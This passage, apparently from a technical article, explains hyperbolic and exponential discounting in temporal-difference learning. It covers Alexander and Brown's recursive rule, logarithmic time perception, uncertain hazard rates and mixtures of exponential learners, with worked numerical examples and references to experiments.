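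The same calculation works for discount curves. A hyperbola with k = 0.09 per second and an exponential that falls as e^(−0.07t) are typical of the steep discounters' choices in the £20 experiment. At the experiment's four delays, the two curves have a correlation of 0.999, so using the wrong one would weaken the measured effect by only about 0.1%. Adding delays of one and two minutes lowers the correlation only to 0.997.

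Comparing the one-minute and two-minute delays directly would be more informative. Under the hyperbola, the reward keeps 16% of its immediate value after one minute and 8% after two, while under the exponential it keeps 1.5% after one minute and almost nothing after two. A clear difference between the responses to the cues for these two delays would therefore count against the exponential.

Activity in a region can also correlate with a TD error even if the region doesn't compute one. If juice follows a cue half the time, and juice counts as a reward of 1, a trained learner expects 0.5. The error is 0.5 when juice comes and −0.5 when it does not, so it correlates perfectly with the juice itself. Researchers can separate the two by changing what people expect while keeping the outcome the same, as McClure and colleagues did with late juice. Niv and Schoenbaum (2008) noted that researchers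 were finding correlates of prediction errors all over the brain, so the problem is widespread. A correlation can show that a region's activity varies with predicted reward or with errors in that prediction, but many different calculations could produce it.

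## Can the learning rule itself be rewritten?

Hyperbolic values don't generally follow a recursion, because two states can have the same value while their rewards are at different distances. This isn't a problem if there is only one reward and the learner knows its size. Suppose the reward is worth 10 and k = 1 per step. A state worth 2.5 must be three steps from the reward, since 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5. The state before it is therefore four steps away and worth 2.

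In *Hyperbolically Discounted Temporal Difference Learning* (2010), William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a TD rule that discounts rewards hyperbolically. Other researchers have kept exponential discounting and changed how the learner measures time.

### Reading the delay from the value

If a reward R is n steps away, its hyperbolic value is V = R/(1 + kn), so R/V = 1 + kn. Each extra step of delay adds k to this ratio:

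R/V(t) = R/V(t+1) + k

Solving for V(t) gives

V(t) = V(t+1)/[1 + kV(t+1)/R]

With R = 10 and k = 1, the values going back from the juice are 10, 10/2 = 5, 5/1.5 = 3.33, and 3.33/1.33 = 2.5. These are the correct hyperbolic values, whereas halving at every step gave the tone only 1.25.

The rule also works for the ten-step wait on which Kurth-Nelson and Redish's directly hyperbolic learner failed. If a state lasts d steps, we add kd to the ratio instead of k. With k = 1, the reward keeps 1/11 of its value whether the wait is one state lasting ten steps or ten states lasting one step each.

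The published rule also allows for rewards along the way. As Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, present it, the rule is

V(t) = [r(t) + V(t+1)]/[1 + kV(t+1)/r̄]

where r(t) is the reward the learner collects on leaving the current state, and r̄ is the total reward it expects on the trial. Without r̄, larger rewards would be discounted much too steeply. With k = 1, a reward of 1 would be worth 0.5 one step earlier, and a reward of 10 only 0.91.

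Multiplying out the fraction turns the rule into a TD error. Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, uses this form to train simulated control systems:

TD error = r + [1 − kV(s)/r̄]V(s′) − V(s)

This is the ordinary TD error with 1 − kV(s)/r̄ in place of γ. In the juice example, this factor is 0.5 at the second pause, where V = 5, and 0.75 at the tone, where V = 2.5. The factor approaches 1 as the value falls, which is why the hyperbola has a long tail.

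Zarr et al. and Kobayashi also consider raising the scaling term to a power. If the power is 2, a single reward R has a value of R/(1 + kn/R), so a reward of 10 is discounted at half the rate of a reward of 5. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones. The curve for each reward is still a hyperbola, since the power changes only its steepness.

### Rules for other curves

The same method works for any discount function that keeps falling as delay increases. The general rule below is our own derivation, not part of Alexander and Brown's model. Write D⁻¹(w) for the delay at which the discount function equals w. Then, for a single reward R,

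V(t) = R × D(D⁻¹(V(t+1)/R) + 1)

The learner divides the next state's value by R to get the reward's current weight, finds the delay with that weight, adds one step, and looks up the new weight. For the q-exponential, this becomes

V(t) = V(t+1)/[1 + (1 − q)k(V(t+1)/R)^(1 − q)]^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, this is Alexander and Brown's rule. As q approaches 1, the power of V(t+1)/R approaches 1 and the denominator approaches e^k. The rule then becomes V(t) = e^(−k)V(t+1), which is standard TD learning with γ = e^(−k).

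We can check an intermediate case with q = 0.5 and k = 1 per step. The discount function is 1/(1 + t/2)², so a reward of 1 is worth 0.444 one step away and 0.25 two steps away. For a value of 0.444, the denominator is (1 + 0.5 × 0.667)² = 1.78, and 0.444/1.78 = 0.25, which matches the two-step value.

Takahashi had asked for a way to build the q-exponential into reinforcement learning, and this rule does so for one reward of known size. The rule depends on R except in the exponential limit. With any other non-exponential discount function, a learner would also need both the reward's size and its current value, because V(t) can be computed from V(t+1) without R only if it is a constant multiple of V(t+1).

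### Where the rule fails

If rewards differ in size, states with the same value can again be at different distances from their rewards, so the learner also needs the size of the reward each state leads to. If every trial ends, a second TD learner without discounting could estimate the total reward still to come, which would mean storing two numbers per state instead of one.

The definition of r̄ can also affect behaviour. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had argued that the rule cannot produce precommitment, which means acting in advance to remove a later temptation. Zarr and colleagues report that in unpublished simulations it can, if r̄ is the reward remaining on the trial instead of the trial's total.

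Punishments create another problem because they can push the discount factor above 1. If V = −2, r̄ = 5 and k = 1, the factor is 1 + 2/5 = 1.4, so carrying the next state's value back a step increases its magnitude. Kobayashi avoids this by splitting rewards and punishments into two positive quantities and learning a separate value for each.

Even when every reward is known, the rule discounts multiple rewards incorrectly. Take two rewards of 5, nine steps apart, with k = 1 and r̄ = 10. At the first reward, the rule gives a value of 5.45, close to the correct 5.50. But a single reward of 10 less than one step away could also give 5.45, and the rule treats both cases the same. So ten steps earlier it gives 0.85, whereas discounting the two rewards separately and adding them gives 0.70.

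Zarr and colleagues describe this as a general property of the rule, in which each reward increases the effective value of others nearby. The published formula can also err slightly in the other direction. If the two rewards are only one step apart, it gives 4.00 one step before the first, while the separate values add up to 4.17. This happens because the formula divides the reward the learner is collecting now as well as the later one. (When Zarr and colleagues tested people on sequences of payments, separate discounting fit their choices better than this rule.)

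In an endless task the difference is larger. With a reward of 1 at every step, the hyperbolic total is infinite, but the rule gives a finite value. If k = 0.01 and r̄ = 1, the reward per step, that value is 10, because (1 + 10)/(1 + 0.01 × 10) = 10. An exponential learner with γ = 0.9 learns the same value. When rewards are steady, the value is the same at every step, so the discount factor is constant and the rule discounts exponentially.

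Uncertainty about the delay also causes errors. Suppose that at a pause, a reward of 10 is equally likely to be one step or nine steps away. With k = 1, the two possibilities are worth 5 and 1, so the pause is worth 3. One step earlier, the reward is either two or ten steps away, and the correct value is the average of 3.33 and 0.91, which is 2.12. The rule instead gives 3/1.3 = 2.31, because it treats the value of 3 as if it came from a guaranteed reward 2⅓ steps away and adds one step to that delay rather than to each of the two possible delays. An exponential learner makes no such error, because multiplying the average by γ gives the same result as multiplying each value by γ and then averaging.

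The result depends on whether the learner applies the rule before or after averaging over the possible next states. If it applies the rule to each next state and then averages the results, it values the pause correctly and misvalues only earlier states. Kobayashi's form of the TD error effectively averages the next values first. From the pause, the next state is either the reward, worth 10, or a state eight steps from the reward, worth 1.11, so the learner would settle on a value of 3.57 for the pause instead of 3.

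### Non-linear Bellman equations

Alexander and Brown's rule belongs to a larger family that van Hasselt and colleagues study. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of a state to the average of r + γV(s′). They replace this sum with any function of the reward and the next value:

V(s) = average of f(r, V(s′))

A useful special case is f = r + g(V(s′)), where a curve g replaces multiplication by γ. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the slope of g always lies between 0 and κ, the update leaves the largest error at most κ times its previous size. With κ below 1, the learner therefore converges on a single set of values, as a standard learner does with γ below 1. If κ is 1, the proof shows only that the largest error cannot grow.

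Alexander and Brown's rule is an example of this borderline case. At steps without a reward, its slope is 1/(1 + kV/R)², which is 1 when V = 0 and less than 1 for any positive V. With k = 1, an update shrinks small errors by about 17% at states worth a tenth of the reward, but by only 2% at states worth a hundredth of it, so no fixed rate of convergence holds for every state. In a task that always ends within a fixed number of steps, the learner can still work backwards from the last state.

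Convergence also does not guarantee hyperbolic values. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, the equation defines the values, so a learner can converge on the wrong total for two rewards.

They also show that a learner can imitate some hyperbolic choices by transforming rewards, with no change to the discounting. Suppose the alternative is always an immediate reward of r. The learner replaces a delayed reward R with

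g(R) = r × e^(η(R/r − 1)), where η = −ln(γ)/k

and leaves zero rewards at zero. It then discounts exponentially. With r = 6, γ = 0.9 and k = 0.1 per step, a reward of 10 becomes 12.1. After six steps this is worth 6.4 and after seven steps 5.8, so the learner will wait six steps for it but not seven. A hyperbolic discounter makes the same choices, valuing the original 10 at 6.25 and 5.88.

The standard convergence guarantees apply to this learner as long as the transformed rewards are bounded. But it can match the hyperbola only when comparing a delayed reward with that one immediate reward. Its discounting is still exponential, so adding the same delay to both options never reverses its preference.

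Changing g can alter attitudes to risk as well as to delay. One of van Hasselt and colleagues' examples is g(V) = (V + 1)^γ − 1 for positive values. Suppose a learner chooses between two actions whose outcomes are both one step away. The first always leads to a state worth 1, while the second has a 1% chance of leading to a state worth 200 and otherwise ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, the actions are worth 0.5 and 1.0 under ordinary discounting, so the learner takes the gamble. Under the non-linear version they are worth 0.41 and 0.13, so it takes the certain option.

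### A logarithmic clock

The other approach is to discount exponentially, but over the time a person perceives. Takahashi proposed in 2005 that people perceive delays logarithmically, following the Weber–Fechner law, by which the perceived strength of a stimulus grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. If a delay t feels like ln(1 + bt) and value falls exponentially at a rate c in perceived time, the discount function is

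D(t) = e^(−c ln(1 + bt)) = 1/(1 + bt)^c

This is the generalised hyperbola, so it is also a q-exponential. With b = 1 per day and c = 1, delays of one, three and seven days feel like 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 units of time. Each increase of 0.69 halves the reward's value, which gives the hyperbolic weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

Some independent evidence supports the perceptual part of this account. Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, report that people who are less sensitive to differences between long delays discount more hyperbolically, and that the overall length people perceive matters too. Takahashi cites evidence that drug abusers and sleep-deprived people, who both discount steeply, also overestimate how much time has passed.

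Choices alone can't distinguish a faster inner clock from a higher discount rate, because exponential discounting depends only on the product of the two. In *Changes in time preference may simply be induced by changes in time perception*, Mitra and Srivastava (2024) simulate a choice between 100 now and 150 in a year. If the year feels like 18 months, the simulated chooser is less willing to wait. Someone analysing its choices by the calendar would overestimate its discount rate by about 50%.

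Researchers can test the account by asking people how long delays feel and then checking whether discounting is exponential in perceived time. Mitra and Srivastava cite a 2009 study that found a constant discount rate in perceived time. *The Q-Exponential Decay of Subjective Probability for Future Reward* reports a less favourable result for the perceived chance of receiving a reward. A logarithmic function described perceived delay better than a straight line (an AIC of 58.2 against 89.1, where lower is better). But even after the researchers converted delays to perceived time, the q-exponential fit much better than the exponential (37.3 against 57.0), which suggests that logarithmic time perception is not the whole explanation.

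Other distortions of time can make exponential discounting look non-exponential. *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice* describes a proposal by Ray and Bossaerts in which the inner clock varies randomly around calendar time. A person who is consistent by the inner clock then looks inconsistent to an observer who uses calendar time. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* tests a model that raises the time in each state to a power before discounting exponentially. With a power of 1/2, a four-second state counts as two units of time, but four one-second states count as four. The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides the wait into states, as it did for the directly hyperbolic learner.

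### When the clock starts

In 2010, Hiroyuki Nakahara and Sivaramakrishnan Kaveri built an inner clock into TD learning and called the result internal-time TD. According to the abstract listed for Dayan and Nakahara (2018), in *Models and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, the model separates the time of the brain's valuation process from the time an experimenter measures. The same TD error can look different on the two clocks, and the model's value function can show exponential discounting at some delays and hyperbolic discounting at others. A logarithmic clock can produce this mixture because ln(1 + bt) is close to bt when bt is small, so the clock runs at a nearly steady rate over short delays and slows down over longer ones.

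The effect on learning depends on the point from which time is measured. If time is always measured from the tone, then with b = 1 per step and c = 1 the discount factors are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Including the time since the tone in each state gives the same factors, so the ordinary recursion works.

Alternatively, the learner could measure every delay from the present moment, restarting the clock at each state. If the juice is worth 10 when received, its discounted value depends on which clock the learner uses, as follows.

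| State | Clock starts at the tone | Clock restarts at each state |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First pause | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Second pause | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Juice | 10 | 10 |

Values stay hyperbolic throughout the wait only if the delay to a reward is measured afresh from each moment. But this rules out the ordinary recursion, because no single discount factor for a step is correct for rewards at different delays.

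The two clocks also differ in whether the chooser's preference changes over time. In the choice between 6 units in five days and 10 units in seven, the chooser initially prefers the 10 under both clocks. After four days, if the clock has kept running, the 10 is valued at 6.25 and the 6 at 5.0, so the chooser still waits. If the clock restarts, the chooser switches to the 6.

Many experiments on preference reversal cannot distinguish these cases because they present each pair of rewards as a new offer. If people measure delay from the time of each offer, someone who never abandons a plan could still choose 6 units in one day over 10 in three, but 10 units in seven days over 6 in five. A better test is to ask the same person about the same two rewards again as the delivery dates get closer.

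The monkey recordings have a similar limitation. Dopamine responses to a picture signalling delayed juice show the juice's value at the start of the wait, when the two clocks agree. A brain signal that tracked value during the wait would be more informative. Two-thirds of the way from the tone to the juice, that signal should be at 75% of its final level with one clock and 50% with the other.

Takahashi's explanation of broken plans requires people to judge delays from the present. He points to evidence that people discount exponentially when they see a calendar date instead of a delay, and suggests that dates reduce the distortion of perceived time. He also suggests that the logarithmic clock could explain subadditive discounting, in which people discount more over a divided delay than an undivided one. With b = c = 1, a reward seven days away has a weight of 1/8. If a person judges the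 wait as separate delays of three and four days, the weight is 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20.

An ordinary TD learner can behave as if its clock starts at the cue without any change to its learning rule. Suppose successive states last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and γ = 1/2 per state. A reward seven seconds after the cue is three states away and worth 1/8, and one 15 seconds after the cue is four states away and worth 1/16. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per second gives exactly the same values. Hussain Shuler studies TD learning with states that stretch over time in a related way in *Rationalizing temporal decision making and the neural representation of time*.

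### A timeline of future rewards

A logarithmic scale of time can also help a learner remember when each reward is due. In *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018) wanted a learner to behave the same way whether events were seconds or hours apart. Exponential discounting makes this difficult. With γ = 0.9, a learner prefers $1.20 in two steps to $1 in one step. When both delays are 100 times longer, it prefers the earlier $1 even to $30,000.

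Power-law discounting, with weights proportional to 1/t, avoids this problem because doubling the delay always halves the value. Hyperbolic discounting approximates this only at long delays. With k = 1, the weight after one step is 1.5 times the weight after two, while the weight after 100 steps is 1.99 times the weight after 200.

The model begins with a memory of recent events. A cue activates a set of units whose activity decays exponentially, each at its own rate. A second layer combines their activity so that each of its units responds at a different time after the cue. These times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and later responses last proportionally longer. Tiganj and colleagues note that neurons called time cells show a similar pattern in mice, rats and monkeys.

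When a reward arrives, the model strengthens the connections between the reward and whichever memory units are active. If the reward came eight seconds after the cue, the strongest connections are to units that respond at about that time. The next time the cue appears, these connections provide a timeline of what is likely to follow and when. The model calculates value by adding up the predicted reward along this timeline. Later units respond more weakly, in inverse proportion to their response times, so the value of a reward falls as 1/t, where t is the delay.

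The timeline needs few units to cover long delays. If each unit's response time is double the previous one's, 11 units cover delays from 1 to 1,024 steps. Tiganj, Shankar and Howard, in *Power-law temporal discounting over a logarithmically compressed timeline*, calculate that the resources needed to look N steps ahead grow with the logarithm of N rather than with N.

Because the timeline keeps rewards at different delays separate, it avoids the errors that Alexander and Brown's rule makes with several rewards or an uncertain delay. The learner can also weight the timeline in other ways. Someone choosing lunch before catching a train, for example, can ignore any meal that would arrive after the train leaves. A single value would merge the two outcomes in another of Tiganj and colleagues' examples, where very hot coffee would burn the drinker's mouth now but be pleasant in a few minutes.

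The timeline model's disadvantage, which Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge, is that it may learn much more slowly than TD when the current state contains everything needed to predict the next. A TD learner that has learned a state's value can immediately use it to update any state that leads there. The timeline model learns from whole sequences instead of from neighbouring states, so it has to encounter the cue followed by the reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024), agents with this kind of memory could transfer what they had learned to slower or faster versions of a task, but they still used exponential discounting.

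The timeline predicts rewards but does not determine which actions to choose. It measures delay from the present, so preferences still reverse under power-law discounting. Up to a constant factor, 6 units in five days are worth 1.20 and 10 units in seven days are worth 1.43. Four days later, they are worth 6.00 and 3.33, so the preference switches to the smaller reward. The timeline also depends on the learner's future actions, so the learner must learn the timeline and its policy together, which Tiganj and colleagues leave to future work.

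## Can many exponential learners add up to a hyperbola?

The timeline model gets its discount curve by dropping the step-by-step TD rule. Another approach keeps that rule but runs many copies of it, each with its own discount factor. Each copy discounts exponentially, but the average of their values can fall hyperbolically with delay.

In the juice example, a learner with γ = 0.9 values the tone at 0.729, one with γ = 0.5 at 0.125, and one with γ = 0.1 at 0.001. Their average is 0.285. Adding more learners, with discount factors evenly spaced between 0 and 1, makes the average approach 0.25, the hyperbolic value for k = 1.

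### Averaging the discount factors

If the discount factors fill the whole range from 0 to 1 evenly, the average weight on a reward t steps away is an integral:

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

The integral of γ^t with respect to γ is γ^(t+1)/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1) at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 0. The average of γ is therefore 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3 and the average of γ³ is 1/4.

The average departs from an exponential because impatient learners contribute a shrinking share of it as the delay grows. Every learner contributes equally to the value of an immediate reward. For a reward ten steps away, half of the average comes from the 6% of learners with γ above 0.94, and their values fall only slightly with each further step.

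Fedus and colleagues give two ways to get a hyperbola with a different k. One raises every discount factor to the power k, which turns the average into 1/(1 + kt). The other keeps the same discount factors but weights them by (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). This weight is 2γ for k = 0.5, which favors patient learners, and 1/(2√γ) for k = 2, which favors impatient ones.

### An unknown hazard

A hazard rate that falls over time can justify hyperbolic discounting. In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Peter Sozou showed that a constant hazard rate can justify it too, if the chooser doesn't know the rate.

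Suppose an animal hides food in a place where thieves are either rare or common, and considers both equally likely. The food has a 90% chance of surviving each day if thieves are rare and a 50% chance if they are common. Its chance of surviving the first day is therefore 70%, so one day's delay removes 30% of its expected value. The eleventh day removes only 10% of what remains, because food that has already lasted ten days is almost certainly in a safe place. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) explains that a decision-maker unsure of the hazard rate should weight each possible rate by the probability that it is the true one.

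Sozou allowed the hazard rate λ (lambda) to be any positive number, with higher rates less likely. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, its density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). For a known λ, the reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible rates gives

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

For k = 1, this is the first integral in another form. A learner that faces a hazard λ should use γ = e^(−λ). If λ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, then γ is uniform between 0 and 1.

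A different belief about the hazard gives a different curve. Fedus and colleagues work out the case where every rate from 0 to a maximum m is equally likely, which gives (1 − e^(−mt))/(mt). With m = 2, the average hazard is 1, the same as for the hyperbola with k = 1. But a reward ten steps away keeps only 5% of its value, against 9% for the hyperbola. The long tail depends on the probability the chooser assigns to a hazard near zero, which is about twice as high under the exponential distribution.

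Sozou's argument justifies hyperbolic discounting at the start of a wait, but not a change of preference during it. With k = 1 per day, a chooser offered 6 units in five days or 10 units in seven initially prefers the 10. If both rewards are still available after four days, the chooser has learned that the hazard is probably low, and the expected hazard rate falls from 1 to 1/5 per day. The chooser therefore still prefers the 10, as it would if it kept measuring both delays from the start. Its preference reverses only if it ignores this evidence or treats the hazard as newly unknown.

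Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested whether people hold beliefs of this kind. They asked 31 students to choose between immediate and delayed hypothetical sums of money, and then to estimate the chance that they would receive each delayed sum. The estimates fell with delay, and a hyperbola fitted them better than an exponential. Students whose estimates fell faster also tended to discount more steeply (correlation 0.47).

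However, risk did not explain how much the students discounted. At the study's median rates, students judged that a payment due in a year had a 66% chance of arriving, but they valued it at 85% of its full amount. If people discounted only for risk and valued each payment at its expected amount, as Sozou assumed, they would have valued it at 66%. Takahashi and colleagues also calculated how strongly each student marked down delayed money for a given drop in its judged chance of arriving. This measure did not correlate significantly with how steeply the student discounted delay, and the researchers concluded that dislike of waiting must also contribute to discounting.

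### The q-exponential as a spread of hazards

The exponential distribution is one of the gamma distributions, a family that can concentrate hazard rates near their mean or spread them widely. Tan, Wei and Zhou (2018) show in *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* that a gamma distribution of hazard rates produces the generalised hyperbola. The q-exponential is the same curve written with different parameters, so the result covers every q below 1.

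The mean of a gamma distribution is the product of its shape and scale parameters. The q-exponential with parameters k and q requires a shape of 1/(1 − q) and a scale of (1 − q)k. The mean hazard is therefore k, whatever the value of q. The standard deviation is k√(1 − q).

Here k is the learners' average discount rate, and q describes how much their rates differ. As q approaches 1, the spread of rates shrinks to zero, so all the learners share one discount factor and discounting is exponential. At q = 0, the spread equals the mean and the curve is a hyperbola. The q of −3.87 that Takahashi found for Tokyo students would require a spread of 2.2 times the mean, with most learners very patient and a few extremely impatient.

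### Which curves a mixture can produce

Sergei Bernstein proved in 1928 exactly which curves are averages of exponentials with positive weights. As Tan and colleagues restate the theorem for discounting, D(t) must be continuous and have derivatives of every order for t > 0, and those derivatives must alternate in sign. So the curve must fall, its fall must slow down, the slowing must slow down, and so on.

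Each time we differentiate e^(−λt), we multiply it by −λ, so its derivatives alternate in sign. Adding such curves with positive weights preserves this pattern, so every mixture has it. The converse, that every curve with this pattern is a mixture, is the harder part of the theorem.

The theorem rules out a q-exponential with q above 1. At q = 2, for example, the formula becomes D(t) = 1 − kt, a straight line that reaches zero at t = 1/k. With k = 0.1 per day, a reward ten days away would be worth nothing. But every learner with γ above zero gives that reward some value, so a positive mixture can be zero at ten days only if all its learners have γ = 0, and then it is zero at every delay after the present.

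Mixtures also cannot reproduce impatience that grows with delay, which Cavagnaro and colleagues found in some people. A mixture's discount rate is an average of its learners' rates. As the delay grows, this average shifts towards the learners with lower rates, so it can only fall or stay the same. Tan and colleagues give e^(−at^b) as another example of a mixture, but this holds only for b up to 1. With b = 2, the curve starts flat and then steepens.

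Negative weights remove this limit, and Fedus and colleagues' version of the mixture allows them. Doubling the values of a learner with γ = 0.8 and subtracting those of a learner with γ = 0.64 gives discount factors of 1, 0.96, 0.87 and 0.76 at delays of zero to three steps. The first step removes 4% of the value, the second 9% of what remains, and the third 12% of what remains after that. Such a combination doesn't correspond to any belief about an unknown hazard, because probabilities cannot be negative.

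Quasi-hyperbolic discounting needs only two learners. One has γ = 0, so it values only the immediate reward, and the other has γ = δ. Adding their values with weights 1 − β and β, respectively, gives the quasi-hyperbolic formula.

This match is exact only when time comes in steps, because in continuous time the curve would have to jump at t = 0. A smooth version replaces the γ = 0 learner with one whose γ is slightly above 0, which gives the two-exponential curve that Takahashi fitted in 2008. *Being serious about non-commitment* uses the same mixture to represent present bias.

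*A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) describes another family, called semi-hyperbolic, in which the extra discounting can last for several periods before the curve becomes exponential. Two learners cannot produce this, and neither can any larger number with positive weights. For the curve to be exactly exponential from the second period on, every learner except the one with γ = δ would have to contribute nothing by then. Only a learner with γ = 0 does that, and it already contributes nothing in the first period.

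### How many learners are enough?

A real system has a finite number of learners, so its average only approximates the integral. The table compares the hyperbola with two sets of ten learners. The first set has equally weighted discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The second has one learner in the middle of each of ten intervals, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and get narrower towards 1. Each learner's weight is the width of its interval, and the discount factors run from 0.25 to 0.999.

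| Delay in steps | Hyperbola, k = 1 | Ten evenly spaced | Ten crowded towards 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0006 | 0.0095 |

The evenly spaced set almost matches the hyperbola at three steps but gives less than half the correct value at 50. By then, more than 99% of its value comes from the learner with γ = 0.95, so the average behaves like an ordinary exponential. The hyperbola gets half its value at 50 steps from learners with γ above 0.986, which the evenly spaced set lacks. The crowded set is slightly less accurate at short delays but much more accurate at long ones.

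The long tail therefore depends on discount factors close to 1, which are the hardest to learn with. In a task that never ends, the contraction argument guarantees that the error shrinks tenfold after 45 full updates for γ = 0.95, but only after about 2,300 for γ = 0.999. If the reward at each step varies independently with a variance of 1, the variance of the discounted total is about 10 for γ = 0.95 and about 500 for γ = 0.999.

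Fedus and colleagues limit the largest discount factor for this reason, which makes the weights too small by a percentage that grows with delay. If the integral for k = 1 stops at 0.99 instead of 1, the weight is 60% of its correct value at 50 steps and 36% at 100 steps. When they used a mixture to value rewards at the ends of paths of different lengths, lowering the largest factor from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the mean squared error from 0.002 to 0.233.

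### Micro-agents

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a complete TD model from such a mixture of many small learners, which they call micro-agents, each with a discount factor drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each micro-agent has its own belief about which state the world is in and how long it has been there, keeps its own table of values, and calculates its own TD error. The whole model's error, which they compare with dopamine recordings, is the average of these errors.

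The hyperbola comes from the micro-agents' separate discount factors and values. Their separate beliefs serve a purpose other than discounting. For example, during a wait with no signal, the micro-agents spread out over many states that look alike, which slows learning.

Each micro-agent needs its own table of values, because raising the average discount factor to a power doesn't give the average of the individual factors' powers. In one simulation, Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave the micro-agents different discount factors but a single shared table. Each update moved the shared value towards a different fraction of the next state's value, and those fractions averaged 1/2. Over a chain of three states, the reward kept 1/8 of its value instead of the 1/4 it would have kept with separate tables, so the model again discounted exponentially. With separate tables, it discounted hyperbolically whether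 the wait was one long state or a chain of short ones.

An animal can take only one action at a time, so the model adds up the micro-agents' estimates of each action's value and chooses an action with probability proportional to its total. At first the model mostly explores at random, but the chance of exploring falls by 5% after every reward.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish used a two-lever version of Mazur's test to find out how the whole model discounted. The slope was the ratio of the two rewards, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, although any single micro-agent would have produced a slope of 1. In a separate measurement with 200 micro-agents, a hyperbola accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the discount curve.

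The voting method explains how learners that never reverse their own preferences can produce a reversal together. In the choice between 6 units in one day and 10 units in three, every learner with γ below 0.775 prefers the 6. With k = 1, these learners favour the 6 by a total of 0.90, while the more patient learners favour the 10 by 0.40, so the 6 wins. Adding four days to both delays changes no learner's preference. But the impatient learners now value both rewards at almost nothing and favour the 6 by only 0.05, while the patient ones favour the 10 by 0.30, so the 10 wins. If every learner had one vote of fixed strength, the 6 would get about 77% of the votes in both cases and there would be no reversal.

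The model could also explain why some people, including smokers and problem gamblers, discount more steeply than others. In the simulations, a higher proportion of impatient micro-agents made the overall curve steeper. When many micro-agents were very patient, many were very impatient, and few were in between, the overall curve was not a hyperbola.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest looking for departures from a hyperbola in very large data sets. They compare discounting with forgetting, which researchers described with hyperbolas until large experiments showed that a sum of exponentials fits better. Long delays would be most useful, because a small set of learners discounts almost exponentially there. Recordings from single dopamine neurons offer a more direct test of whether the brain contains many discount factors.

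### Several rewards and uncertain delays

Alexander and Brown's rule misvalued sequences of rewards and rewards with uncertain delays, but a mixture of exponential learners makes neither error. Each learner values a sequence as the sum of its discounted rewards, so the average value of the sequence across learners equals the sum of the average values of its rewards. For example, if one reward of 5 is ten steps away and another is nineteen steps away, a learner with discount factor γ values the pair at 5γ^10 + 5γ^19. Averaging over all the learners gives 5/11 + 5/20 = 0.70, the correct hyperbolic value.

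Averaging the learners also gives the correct value when the delay is random. If a reward of 10 is equally likely to be two or ten steps away, each learner's value estimate is 5γ² + 5γ^10, and the average is 5/3 + 5/11 = 2.12. Fedus and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed policy, if D(t) is a weighted mixture of exponentials, the value under D is the same mixture of the exponential values. Each learner follows an ordinary Bellman equation, so it keeps the usual convergence guarantee.

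The mixture stores more than one number per state, so the earlier argument that no formula can pass hyperbolic values back from state to state does not apply to it. In that argument's example, a reward of 1 one step away and a reward of 2 three steps away are both worth 0.5 to a hyperbolic discounter. A learner with γ = 0.5 values them at 0.50 and 0.25, while one with γ = 0.9 values them at 0.90 and 1.46. Together, the learners' values keep the information about delay that the single number loses. One step earlier, the averages of all the learners' values for the two rewards are 1/3 and 2/5, which match the hyperbolic values.

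In an endless task, the result depends on which learners are in the set. A reward of 1 at every step has an infinite hyperbolic value, so Fedus and colleagues consider only tasks with finite totals. Any finite set of learners still gives this stream a finite value, 4.3 for the evenly spaced set and 8.0 for the crowded set, but neither approximates the hyperbolic total.

The proof also requires all the learners to evaluate the same policy. If each learner assumed that the agent would later take whichever action had the highest value by that learner's own estimate, the average of their estimates might not be the value of any policy the agent could follow.

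### Testing the mixture with sequences of payments

Zarr and colleagues tested the two models on people, using the difference in how the models treat sequences. They asked 25 people to make hypothetical choices between an immediate sum and a delayed one. The delayed option was usually three payments of $1,000, one or five years apart, with the first due in three months to seven years. The researchers adjusted the immediate sum over 14 choices to find the amount each person considered equal to the sequence.

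With k = 0.08 per month and payments due in one, two and three years, discounting each payment separately gives a total of $1,110, while Alexander and Brown's rule gives about $1,250.

Separate hyperbolic discounting fitted people's answers better than the recursive rule. Its average Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for a better fit and penalises extra parameters, was 324.6, compared with 327.0 for the recursive rule. The difference was small but consistent across people, and statistically significant. Because people's answers were noisy, with an average error of $272 around the fitted curves, the researchers also checked that the method could tell the two models apart. They simulated data from each model with a similar amount of noise, and in both cases the model that had generated the data fitted significantly better.

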